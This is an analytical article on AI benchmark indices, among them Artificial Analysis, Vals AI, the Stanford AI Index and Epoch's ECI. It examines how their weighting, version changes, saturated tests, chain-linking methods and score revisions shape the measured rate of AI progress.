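Some scores reflect more than one model. Anthropic's safety system sent some requests meant for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, which affected about 8 percent of the tasks in the index, mostly scientific questions. Fable 5's score of 64.9 points therefore measures the product that customers got and may slightly understate what the underlying model could do.

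Describing a rise in the index as "5.7 percent more performance" is also misleading. A model can earn points for declining to answer, and the zero point of the AA-Briefcase scale is arbitrary. A score of zero on the index therefore doesn't mean zero ability, and a score of 60 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 30.

After version 4.1.1, new versions came too quickly to measure a yearly trend. Artificial Analysis introduced four in September and version 5.0 in October. Version 4.0 is the only 2026 version with more than two months of data, and its rate of roughly 28 to 35 points a year depends mostly on a few releases. On version 5.0, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the September model 50 points at its second-highest setting and 49 at its highest.

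### The Vals Index

Vals AI, another company that tests models, combines results from finance, coding, legal and tax work. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) weights each field by a corresponding industry's share of the US economy:

```
index = (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × legal + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3
```

The index averages two tests for its finance score, three for coding and two for legal work, and uses a single test for tax. Finance makes up 52 percent of the index and coding 37 percent. A ten-point gain on either finance test raises the index by 2.6 points, while the same gain on either legal test raises it by 0.4.

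On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 70.06 points and Gemini 4 Neon was third with 69.23. Their results by field were:

| | Finance | Coding | Legal | Tax | Index | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 70.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.6 | 72.5 | 38.0 | 54.9 | 69.2 | 59.5 |

Gemini 4 Neon scored 12 points higher in legal work and 23 points higher in tax, but its overall score was lower because the index gives these fields so little weight. With equal weights, it would have led by 7 points.

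Weighting by economic output gives the index a clearer rationale than equal categories do, but an industry's size doesn't show how much of its work AI can do. The coding weight comes from the whole information sector, which also includes publishing and telecommunications. Vals AI itself calls the approach a "vast oversimplification". The index also uses two finance tests, one of them about building financial models in Excel, to represent all of banking and insurance.

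Vals AI plots each laboratory's best score over time, starting in July 2026, but does not state a yearly growth rate. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on Artificial Analysis' index by 4 September, scores 63.55 on the current version of Vals AI's index. The frontier therefore rose by at most 6.5 points in the 82 days to 25 November, a rate of at most 29 points a year. The real rate may be lower, because Vals AI omits Claude Fable 5.1, which might have scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's score rose to 66.36 with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, a rate of about 14 points a year.

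Vals AI publishes standard errors, which help in judging small gaps between models' scores. For tests that it runs several times, it calculates the error from the differences between runs. For example, if three runs give 60, 62 and 64 percent, the standard error is 1.15 points. This reflects random variation between runs of the same test, but not the possibility that other tasks would have favoured another model.

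To save money, the index uses 60 tasks from one coding test, chosen to reproduce the results of the full set. The average error is 1.4 points on that test, or less than 0.2 points on the index.

Vals AI also had an index for work with images and other media in finance, software engineering and education, but has archived it. Artificial Analysis' six industry indices share many evaluations, and all six include AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Claude Fable 5 led all six when they came out, while the lower rankings varied by industry. Because the indices share so many tests, these six first places are much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

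### Who pays, and what outsiders can check

Artificial Analysis sells to some of the companies it ranks. In a promotional report from the end of 2025, it offers AI laboratories and other businesses subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter. It also sells "AI Launch Support", which includes performance figures, brand assets and independent validation for a new model. The company announced that it had worked with Anthropic to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 before their release, but the announcements don't state whether Anthropic paid. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* discloses that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng is an investor in the company.

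None of this shows that a customer has bought a better score. The more realistic concern is that laboratories, which want good launch figures and are potential customers, could influence which tests the company chooses and how it presents the results. Some of the tests also come from companies with a commercial stake in the field. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, sells a coding agent, and Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, sells training data to AI developers.

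Vals AI promotes its index to organisations deciding whether to use AI, but its index page does not list its customers or funders. One of its legal tests comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers.

Outsiders can check only part of either index. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, weights, scoring rules and the software it uses to run several of the tests. The tasks are public for four evaluations that together carry 40 percent of the weight: GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and the two Terminal-Bench tests. Another laboratory could rerun these, but it might be expensive, since running the older Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200.

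The company keeps other tests private so that developers can't train on them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 40 percent of the index as held-out, twice as much as before. This share consisted of AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and the solutions to CritPt. These tests have the same combined weight in version 5.0.1, and the private tasks in AutomationBench-AA add another 5 percent. Vals AI keeps six of its eight tests private, and these determine about 84 percent of its index.

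Private tests make it harder for a developer to raise its score by training on the answers, but readers must then trust the company that runs them. An outside auditor with access to the private tasks could check the scores without publishing the questions.

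## What the Stanford AI Index reports record each year

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index. According to HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the Index has tracked the field since 2017 under a steering committee of academics and industry experts. It gives no overall score for AI capability. HAI does publish a composite score for countries, but it measures national AI activity rather than what models can do.

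For the chapter on technical performance, the AI Index team collects scores from leaderboards, public repositories, and companies' papers, blog posts and product announcements. In both Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and its *AI Index Report 2026*, the team assumes that the companies' figures are accurate. According to the 2025 edition, developers' scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU have differed by as much as five percentage points from what academic researchers later measured. An error of that size is small compared with a gain of 50 points, but some yearly gains are only about five points.

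### Headline gains in three editions

HAI mostly reports progress as the percentage-point rise in the best score on a benchmark. The main figures in the 2025 edition came from three benchmarks introduced in 2023: MMMU (college-level questions with images), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (real software problems). For the 2024 edition, the table gives the first scores on these benchmarks, as HAI restated them a year later.

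| Edition | Benchmark | Start | End | Gain in points | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MMMU | New | 59.4% | – | End of 2023 |
| 2024 | GPQA Diamond | New | 38.8% | – | End of 2023 |
| 2024 | SWE-bench | New | 4.4% | – | End of 2023 |
| 2025 | MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% | 18.8 | End of 2023 to January 2025 |
| 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% | 48.9 | End of 2023 to December 2024 |
| 2025 | SWE-bench | 4.4% | 71.7% | 67.3 | End of 2023 to early 2025 |
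| 2026 | MMMU | 78.2% | 88.2% | 10.0 | January 2025 to February 2026 |
| 2026 | GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 93.0% | 5.3 | December 2024 to 2025 |
| 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% | 38.3% | 29.5 | 2024 to 2025 |
| 2026 | OSWorld (computer use) | About 12% | 66.3% | About 54 | 2024 to 2025 |
| 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, relative to humans | About 60% | Close to 100% | About 40 | 2024 to 2025 |

The gains for 2025 are calculated correctly, but two of the three use o3's scores as their endpoint, and OpenAI had at that point shared o3 only with selected testers. OpenAI's o1, which customers could use, scored 77.3 percent on GPQA Diamond. Using that score instead reduces the gain from 48.9 to 38.5 points. On SWE-bench, the next-best entry, a system built around o1, scored 64.6 percent, which would make the gain 60.2 points.

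Stanford HAI says that the 71.7 percent score is from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, but doesn't say which set the 4.4 percent score is from. If the earlier score came from the full set of 2,294 problems, the two are not strictly comparable, though the gain would still be very large given the low starting score.

The gains that make headlines are larger than typical ones. The top score on MVBench, a test of video understanding, rose only 4.9 points, from 69.2 percent in the 2025 edition to 74.1 percent in the 2026 edition. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the top score rose from 84.0 to 91.2 percent, but mostly because the 2025 ranking omits o1. That model came out in December 2024 and has 89.3 percent in the 2026 ranking. If o1 is counted from its release, the rise over the following year is 1.9 points.

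A large gain can also fall short of expectations. In early 2025, "Humanity's Last Exam" speculated that scores on its benchmark could pass 50 percent by the end of the year. The best score in the 2026 AI Index is 38.3 percent.

### The same 20 points from 30 percent and from 75

Suppose one model's benchmark score rises from 30 to 50 percent and another's rises from 75 to 95 percent. Both solve 20 more tasks per hundred, but the first model's failures per hundred tasks fell from 70 to 50, a cut of 29 percent, while the second's fell from 25 to 5, a cut of 80 percent. The ratio of right to wrong answers grew 2.3-fold for the first model and 6.3-fold for the second.

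On the ECI's curve for a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, the first rise corresponds to 10.6 points of capability and the second to 23.1. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about nine months to make the first rise and twenty months to make the second.

HAI's figures for GPQA Diamond show the effect. The yearly gain fell about ninefold in percentage points, from 48.9 to 5.3, but only about fourfold in log-odds, from 2.42 to 0.62. The slowdown therefore looks more than twice as severe in percentage points.

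### Scores relative to humans

HAI also publishes a chart that puts different benchmarks on a common scale by dividing the year's best score on each one by a human score on the same test. Human experts score 81.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, so o3's 87.7 percent becomes 108 percent of the human level, and the later record of 93.0 percent becomes 115 percent.

Scores divided by a human baseline still have a ceiling. A perfect score on GPQA Diamond would be 123 percent of the human level, so the line has to flatten as models approach that limit. On OSWorld, where the human score is 72.35 percent, the limit is 138 percent. The "human level" also refers to different groups of people, computer science students for OSWorld and subject experts for GPQA.

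HAI changed the human baseline on its MMMU chart from a medium human expert (82.6 percent) in the 2025 report to the best human expert (88.6 percent) in the 2026 report. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2 percent, 5.6 points above the medium expert and 0.4 points below the best.

The claim that SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60 percent to nearly 100 in a year comes from Stanford HAI's discussion of this human-baseline chart. These figures can't be raw scores, because the top score in the same chapter's SWE-bench ranking is 76.8 percent, and the highest anywhere in the chapter is about 77. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported the claimed figures as raw scores.

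Reading the figures as percentages of the human level explains the final one but not the starting one. HAI does not state the human score for SWE-bench Verified, but if a raw score of 77 is close to 100 percent of it, the human score must be around 80. The starting figure of 60 percent would then be a raw score of about 48, yet the 2025 edition had already reported 71.7, or about 90 percent of the human level. The raw gain over the year was therefore roughly 29 points from the lower start or 5 from the higher one, and neither supports a rise of 40 points in the share of problems solved.

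In the 2026 edition, HAI also writes that 42 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, are invalid, but its chart may support only a much weaker claim about the whole test. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. That reading would also fit better with the 2025 edition, in which the best system scored 97.7 percent on GSM8K. Such a score would be surprising if nearly half the questions were unusable, unless models had memorised the faulty answers.

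### Gaps between the leading models

HAI uses Arena ratings mainly to compare competitors. In the 2025 edition, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models had shrunk from 11.9 to 5.4 percent. In March 2026, the best closed model led the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, by 49 points, or 3.4 percent.

The percentages mean little because Arena's zero point is arbitrary. HAI's summary gives the same gap as 3.3 percent, apparently because it divides by the higher rating instead of the lower one. The 49-point gap is more meaningful, since it implies that the closed model should win about 57 percent of votes.

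A narrowing gap shows that competitors are catching up with the leader, but not how fast the leader is improving. The ratings behind the 2026 chart are more useful for measuring growth. OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points in May 2023, when the chart begins, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 in March 2026. That is a gain of about 64 points a year, in line with the 61 to 68 estimated from Arena's November board.

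### What carries over to the next edition

The contents list of the 2025 technical chapter has 28 benchmarks and leaderboards. Only 14 of them appear by name in the 2026 list, which has 33 entries. HAI had good reason to drop some of the others, because the best scores had reached 100 percent on HumanEval (programming), 97.7 percent on GSM8K and 97.9 percent on MATH (competition mathematics). But because HAI replaced half the tests in a year, the average score of one edition can't be compared with that of the next.

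A benchmark may change between editions even if it keeps its name. The top FrontierMath scores, 25.2 percent in the 2025 edition and 31.3 percent in the 2026 edition, understate progress because the later figure covers only Tier 4, the hardest problems, on which models had scored close to zero in 2024. The 2025 SWE-bench Verified ranking mixed different software systems built around models, whereas the 2026 ranking includes only models tested with the same software. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use external tools, now gives 40 percent of its weight to work by AI agents.

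The human-baseline chart is more consistent from year to year. The 2026 version keeps all eight benchmarks from the 2025 version and adds OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and AIME, a mathematics competition. But several of the older lines, including those for image classification and MMLU, had already reached the human level and have little room left to rise. Most of the visible change therefore comes from newer tests, which HAI added while models were still improving quickly on them.

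### Dates and delays

For its 2025 report, HAI collected the data comparing AI with humans in early January and most other scores by mid-February, and it published the report in April. It released the next edition on 13 April 2026 (Stanford HAI, *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report*, 2026). In that edition, the chart for GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, ends in September 2025, the one for SWE-bench in February 2026, and the ones for Arena in March 2026.

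When scores on a benchmark rise quickly, even a short reporting delay leaves out a lot of progress. The best score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, rose by nearly 5 points a month over the year to February 2026. At that pace, the February score would have been about 10 points out of date by April. On GAIA, the top score rose from 20 to 74.5 percent in the last eight months of the chart, and a reader in April had no results for the seven months after that.

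Uneven periods between scores affect the growth rate, but a constant delay would not, since it would move the start and end dates equally. For example, scores on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity problems published in August 2024, rose from 15 to 93 percent. If the first score dates from that August and the last from February 2026, the rise is 52 points a year. If the first dates from December 2024, it is 67 points a year. Either way, treating the full 78 points as a yearly gain would overstate the pace.

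### A record that stays fixed

Epoch AI and Arena recalculate old scores as new data come in, but a printed edition of the AI Index preserves what people knew at the time. For February 2025, Stanford HAI first reported that Google led Arena with 1,385 points and that DeepSeek's best model had 1,362. A year later, Stanford HAI used Arena's style-corrected history for the same month, which put OpenAI's o1 first among American models with 1,405 points, 5 ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Buyers and policymakers in February 2025 saw the earlier figures, but the later ones are better for comparing models across years.

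HAI names a source and year under each chart, so a reader can trace a surprising figure to the leaderboard or paper it came from. The reports also cover far more than language models. According to Stanford HAI, the full 2026 edition has nine chapters, including separate ones on the economy, science, medicine, education and public opinion. Its technical chapter includes tests that none of the composite indices in the earlier sections use. In a competition set in simulated homes, for example, the best robot-control system fully completed 12.4 percent of household tasks. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model answered 50.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 90 percent for humans.

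## How version changes and saturated tests alter the measured rate

In June 2026, Tokenfeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on* reported that the model scored 64.9 points on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks later and topped the index with 61 points, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By then the index had moved to version 4.1, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 60. A graph of the two published records would show the top score falling by about four points, even though it rose by one point on version 4.1.

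Artificial Analysis often rebases its index, which leaves breaks in the series. Epoch AI instead recalculates all past ECI scores, so its series has no breaks but old scores keep changing.

### What Artificial Analysis has changed

Artificial Analysis's published version history runs from version 1.0 in January 2024 to version 5.0.1 in November 2026. Nine of the versions date from 2026. Version 2.1 was the shortest-lived, lasting one day in August 2025.

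| Version | Start | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | Added IFBench and AIME 2025, dropped MATH-500 and AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | Added AA-LCR |
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | Added Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Upgraded or replaced three tests, dropped IFBench, moved weight to work with tools |
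| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Changed the graders of three tests, updated a fourth test |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Added AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 in place of older tests |
| 4.3.1 | September 2026 | Changed the judges of two tests |
| 4.3.2 | September 2026 | Changed how it calculates two sets of ratings |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Added three tests, dropped four, rebalanced the weights |
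| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Regraded CritPt |

None of the ten tests in version 4.0 is in version 5.0.1 unchanged. Artificial Analysis dropped five: GDPval-AA (office work), SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents), IFBench (following instructions) and GPQA Diamond. It replaced τ²-Bench Telecom, a simulation of customer service, with a banking version and then with AutomationBench-AA. The other four remain, but in new editions. AA-Omniscience, for example, had 6,000 questions in January and now has 3,000.

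Replacing tests causes the biggest breaks in the scores. For version 4.0, the company swapped three tests that leading models had nearly mastered for three harder ones and also changed the weights. VentureBeat reported that top models then scored 50 or below, compared with 73 before. On CritPt, one of the new tests, the best model scored 11.5 percent.

Changing the weights can change an index score even if no test is added. If the leading model scores 80 percent on one test and 30 percent on another, moving a tenth of the total weight from the first to the second lowers its index score by 5 points. GDPval-AA's weight fell from 20 percent in June to 10 percent in September and zero in October.

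Artificial Analysis can't always choose when to change graders, because the graders are commercial AI models that their developers eventually withdraw. This happened to the graders of AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA while version 4.0 was in use. Any company that uses such graders will have to replace them eventually, even if it wants to keep its index unchanged for years.

Artificial Analysis also changed the reference points for GDPval-AA, its ratings for office work. In June it set human experts at 1,000. In September it instead set an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. GPT-5.2's January rating of 1,442 therefore can't be compared with ratings on either later scale.

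Version 4.3.2 also introduced Crowd-BT, a form of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. Suppose a model is 200 points better than its opponent and should win 76 percent of comparisons, but the judge reverses the right verdict one time in ten. The model then wins only 71 percent, and an ordinary fit would put its lead at 154 points. Crowd-BT estimates how reliable the judges are and can recover the full 200. On AA-Briefcase, the 46-point difference equals about a third of an index point. The correction widens the gap between strong and weak models, which slightly increases measured growth.

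### How a ceiling flattens an average

An average of percentages rises more slowly as its tests saturate, even if models keep improving at the same pace. Suppose an index is the plain average of three tests, on which the leading model scores 80, 50 and 20 percent. The frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, and each test has a slope of 0.1, so the log-odds of each score rise by 1.4 a year.

After one year the scores are 94, 80 and 50 percent, and the average has risen from 50 to 74.8. The average reaches 91.0 after two years and 97.5 after three, so the yearly gain has shrunk from 24.8 points to 6.5.

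Now suppose the company sometimes replaces the easiest test with a new one on which the leader scores 20 percent. The gains below compare scores within one version of the index, so they leave out the drop in the leader's score at each replacement.

| | No replacement | One replacement, after two years | A replacement every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in year 1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Gain in year 2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 24.8 |
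| Gain in year 3 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 24.8 |

The models are the same in all three columns, but the measured growth rate in the third year is 6.5, 16.2 or 24.8 points, depending only on when the company replaced its tests. If the company replaced them every year, the published score would repeatedly climb from 50 to 75 and drop back to 50, so someone who ignored the version numbers would see no long-term progress.

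A new test restores the slope only if models can already do some of it, because scores change little on a test that is much too hard or much too easy. If the leader scored 1.5 percent on the replacement after two years, instead of 20, the gain in year 3 would be 7.5 points, hardly more than with no replacement.

Saturation can affect a composite long before its total gets near 100. A score of 73 might come from some tests at 95 percent and others at 40. A test at 93 percent with a tenth of the weight can add at most 0.7 points to the total. Any growth beyond that has to come from the other tests, so the index behaves like one with fewer tests.

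The timing of replacements also depends on how fast models improve. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 on 4 September 2026, it said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. It then brought forward some of its plans for version 5 because the frontier was moving so quickly. New versions therefore tend to arrive after fast progress has saturated the old tests, and they start with tests in the range where an average rises fastest. This probably makes growth rates within a version somewhat higher than a fixed set of tests would show over several years.

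### Joining the versions together

Statisticians face the same problem with consumer prices, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They solve it by chain-linking. Suppose a price index stands at 120 in December, when the statisticians switch to a new basket of goods whose index starts at 100. If the new index reaches 103 in June, prices have risen 3 percent, so the old series continues at 120 × 1.03, or 123.6. They need December prices for both baskets to make the link.

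For an AI index, the link is a bridge model, one with a score on both versions. Suppose the same model scored 73 on version 3.0 and 50 on version 4.0. GPT-5.2, which led the new version, was probably that model. At the end of May, Claude Opus 4.8 had 61 points on version 4.0. There are at least three ways to convert this to the old scale:

- **Adding the difference.** The bridge model lost 23 points, so 61 becomes 84.
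- **Multiplying by the ratio.** The bridge model's old score was 1.46 times its new one, so 61 becomes 89.
- **Shifting the log-odds.** The log-odds of 73 percent is 0.99 higher than that of 50 percent. Adding 0.99 to the log-odds of 61 percent gives 81.

Multiplication makes less sense here than for a price index, because this index has no meaningful zero and a price index exists to measure percentage changes. Adding assumes that a point is worth the same on both versions, which is doubtful when the new tests are harder. The log-odds method at least allows for the ceiling on scores, but it treats the whole index as one test.

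The same methods can extend the series to 1 September, when Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 points on version 4.1.1. Two models with scores on more than one version link 4.1.1 back to 4.0. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 and 61 on 4.1, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on 4.1 and 64.9 on 4.0.

| Method | 31 May, on the version 3.0 scale | Points a year since January | 1 September, on the version 3.0 scale | Points a year since January |
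|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 81 | 20 | 86 | 19 |
| Adding | 84 | 28 | 92 | 29 |
| Multiplying | 89 | 40 | 101 | 43 |

The growth rate in the bottom row is more than double the rate in the top row, even though both use the same models and test results. Multiplying also produces a score above 100 percent, which is impossible for an average of percentages.

Most of the disagreement between the three methods comes from the one large break in January. On the version 4.0 scale, all three put Claude Fable 5.1 at about 69 points, a rise of 29 points a year. The later breaks were only 2 to 5 points, too small for the choice of method to matter much. A linked series for 2026 is therefore fairly reliable if it starts with version 4.0 and keeps that scale. Because most published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 25 to 33 points a year. Without any links, the rise from 50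 to 66 would give a rate of about 25 points a year.

The choice of bridge model can also affect the linked scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both lost about 5 points in the move to version 4.1, so using either as the bridge gives about the same result. In the move to 4.1.1, however, Claude Opus 5 gained about 2 points, while most models changed by less than one. Using a typical model as the bridge instead of Claude Opus 5 would raise the linked September score by a point or two.

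The link to version 5 is much worse. Claude Fable 5.1 lost 17 points, from 66 on 1 September to 49 on version 5.0 at its highest setting. It had been ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later listed that model at 57 points. This score is probably from version 5.0.1, because the page already recommends the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, GPT-6 Astra went from behind Claude Fable 5.1 to 8 points ahead without either model changing.

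The regrading of CritPt in version 5.0.1 can't explain a change of that size, since the test carries only 10 percent of the weight. More likely, GPT-6 Astra is better suited to the new mix of tests. Basing the link from version 4.2 to version 5 on GPT-6 Astra instead of Claude Fable 5.1 would change it by at least 7 points, which is about three months of progress at 29 points a year. Averaging over many bridge models would make the link steadier, but the two indices would still measure somewhat different things.

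Artificial Analysis could avoid linking for recent models by running them on the current tests. This would work less well for older models, because developers withdraw them and a model from 2023 would score so close to zero on version 5.0.1 that the exact number would mean little.

### How the ECI revises its past

On the ECI, every model with scores on both an old and a new benchmark links the two, and Epoch AI recalculates these links for each edition. The index had nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with scores for 264 models.

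The table shows some scores as first reported, in an edition from summer 2026, in the September data, and in a later edition where the best score is 173.

| Model | First reported | Summer 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Later edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | – | 142.7 | 142.7 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 146.9 | 146.9 | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 149.6 | 150.0 | 152 |
| GPT-5 Pro | – | 150.5 | 150.3 | 151 |
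| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 153.4 | 153.1 | 153 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | 161.3 | 161.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 161.0 | 162.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 | – | 161.6 | – |

The first scores come from news reports by Tech Jacks Solutions for GPT-5.5 Pro (*Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*), ProPakistani for Claude Fable 5, and the newsletter Smol AI for Claude Opus 5. Older models' scores have changed less. GPT-4's score rose from 125.8 in December 2025 to 126.2 in September 2026, and o1's changed by less than 0.1 between the last two editions before the switch to the Bayesian fit.

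Scores for new models are less stable, probably because Epoch AI has fewer results for them at first. All three models with an early score in the table later gained 1.5 to 3 points, but scores don't always rise. Between the summer and September editions, Muse Spark lost 2.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 1.3, while GPT-5.5's score barely changed.

Claude Fable 5 lost the record and regained it through such revisions. In mid-June, ProPakistani reported that it was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. It was 0.3 points behind in Epoch AI's summer edition and 0.8 points ahead by September.

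Switching from the summer scores to the September scores has a modest effect on the growth rate. A straight line fitted to nine record-setting models, from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, rises by 12.8 points a year with the summer scores and 13.3 with the September scores. If GPT-5.5 Pro had kept its original score of 159, the September figure would be 12.3. Using only the first and last of these models gives a bigger change, from 12.1 to 14.1 points a year.

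An analyst can easily avoid most of that error by taking all scores from one edition. An analyst who instead records each score on the day it appears and never updates it would mix early estimates for new models with settled ones for old models. In the three cases above, that would have made progress look slower than it does now.

### What the anchors hide

The ECI's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are fixed at 20 points apart. They were released 413 days apart, so revisions to the index can't change the rate of increase between them, which is 17.7 points a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to keep both anchor scores as new benchmarks are added.

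If new results suggest that the two anchors are closer in ability than Epoch AI thought, the gap between them stays at 20 points and the other gaps grow. Ho and colleagues put the anchors 0.84 raw units apart. If new data reduced this to 0.80 and left every other raw distance from GPT-5 the same, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 would grow from 11.7 points to 12.3, and all growth after GPT-5 would look 5 percent faster. The ECI growth rates for 2026 and every other period outside the anchors therefore measure progress relative to the estimated progress between the anchors.

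November's switch to a Bayesian fit was a larger revision than most. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the source of the table's later scores, puts that model 2 points above its September score and Gemini 3 Pro almost where it was. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4, about 5 points above the September trend. The shifts of 0 to 2 points in the older models suggest that the new method accounts for less than half of that gap. But those models are 20 points below the leader, and the method could have raised scores near the top by more.

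Scores within the later edition can also be compared without crossing the break. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 153 points, and the best score a year later was 173. That rise of about 20 points is well above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated in September, and mixing editions can't be the reason for the difference. Two endpoints are weak evidence of a new trend, though, especially since Gemini 3 Pro was about a point below the September line when it came out.

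Saturated tests don't slow the ECI's growth as they slow an average's, but they provide little information about how capable the newest models are. On a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro scored 20 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5 percent, but the best model has reached 100 percent. Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks to measure the next models. Until it has enough results from those benchmarks, the estimated growth at the frontier depends on only a few tests.

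### Correcting faulty tests

Some revisions fix grading errors rather than make the tests harder. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis corrected wrong and ambiguous answers in AA-LCR. It also raised the time limit for checking SciCode programs from 60 to 300 seconds, because correct but slow programs had failed under the old limit.

Wrong answer keys reduce measured growth because a strong model loses more points to them than a weak one. Suppose 5 percent of a test's answers are wrong. A new model that can solve 90 percent of the questions scores 85.5 percent, and an old model that can solve 20 percent scores 19. The gap between them is 66.5 points instead of 70. Regrading both models with a corrected key restores the 70-point gap. Regrading only the new one widens the gap to 71 points and makes the correction look like progress. Artificial Analysis avoided this in version 5.0.1 by regrading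 all models on CritPt.

Epoch AI keeps the old and revised versions of FrontierMath in the ECI as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty. Older models that were never tested on the new version therefore keep their place on the scale, and models with scores on both versions link the two. However, errors in the old version still affect the index. FrontierMath also now counts as four benchmarks, two versions of each of its two parts, which gives mathematics more influence on the index.

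## Where the indices disagree about the pace, and why

GPT-5.5 scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the ECI and about 10 points higher on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.8 points on the ECI and by about 12 on the other index. A point is a different unit on each index, so the larger gains on the Artificial Analysis index don't mean faster progress.

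### The same models in months of progress

One way to remove the units is to divide each gain by the yearly rise of that index's own frontier:

```
months of progress = 12 × gain / yearly rise of the frontier
```

The yearly rise is 14 points on the ECI and about 70 on Arena. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index was in use for less than six months, but its table also includes older models. In lmlearning.cn's copy of the table, o3 has 38 points and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 13 months later, has 61. That is about 21 points a year, slower than the yearly rate of 28 to 35 measured over the first half of 2026. The copy has at least one obvious mistake, a score of 10 for Gemini 3 Flash, but o3's place just above Gemini 2.5 Pro is plausible.

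| | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 4.4 months | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| Gain on the ECI | 5.4 points | 7.8 points | 1.6 points |
| ECI gain in months | 4.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Gain on Artificial Analysis 4.0 | about 10 points | about 12 points | about 9 points |
| Artificial Analysis gain in months | 5.7 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
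| Gain on Arena | unknown | at most 25 points | at most 22 points |
| Arena gain in months | unknown | at most 4.3 | at most 3.8 |

The Arena figures are upper limits because Arena's November 2026 board shows no score for any of these six models. None of them is in the top 15, so each has at most 1,493 points, assuming Arena hasn't removed it. Early in the year, BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a rating of 1,468 and placed Gemini 3 Pro above Gemini 3 Flash, which had 1,471. These earlier scores are fairly safe to compare with November's because Claude Opus 4.6's score hardly changed. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* lists it at 1,502 ± 6, based on about 12,000 votes, and it had 1,503 in November.

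When converted to months of progress, the gains of the GPT and Claude models are nearly the same on the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, and fairly close to the actual time between releases. The indices differ on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained little on the ECI and a lot on the Artificial Analysis index. Assuming a pace of 28 points a year instead of 21 for the Artificial Analysis index would cut its gains in months by a quarter, but the indices would still differ on Gemini.

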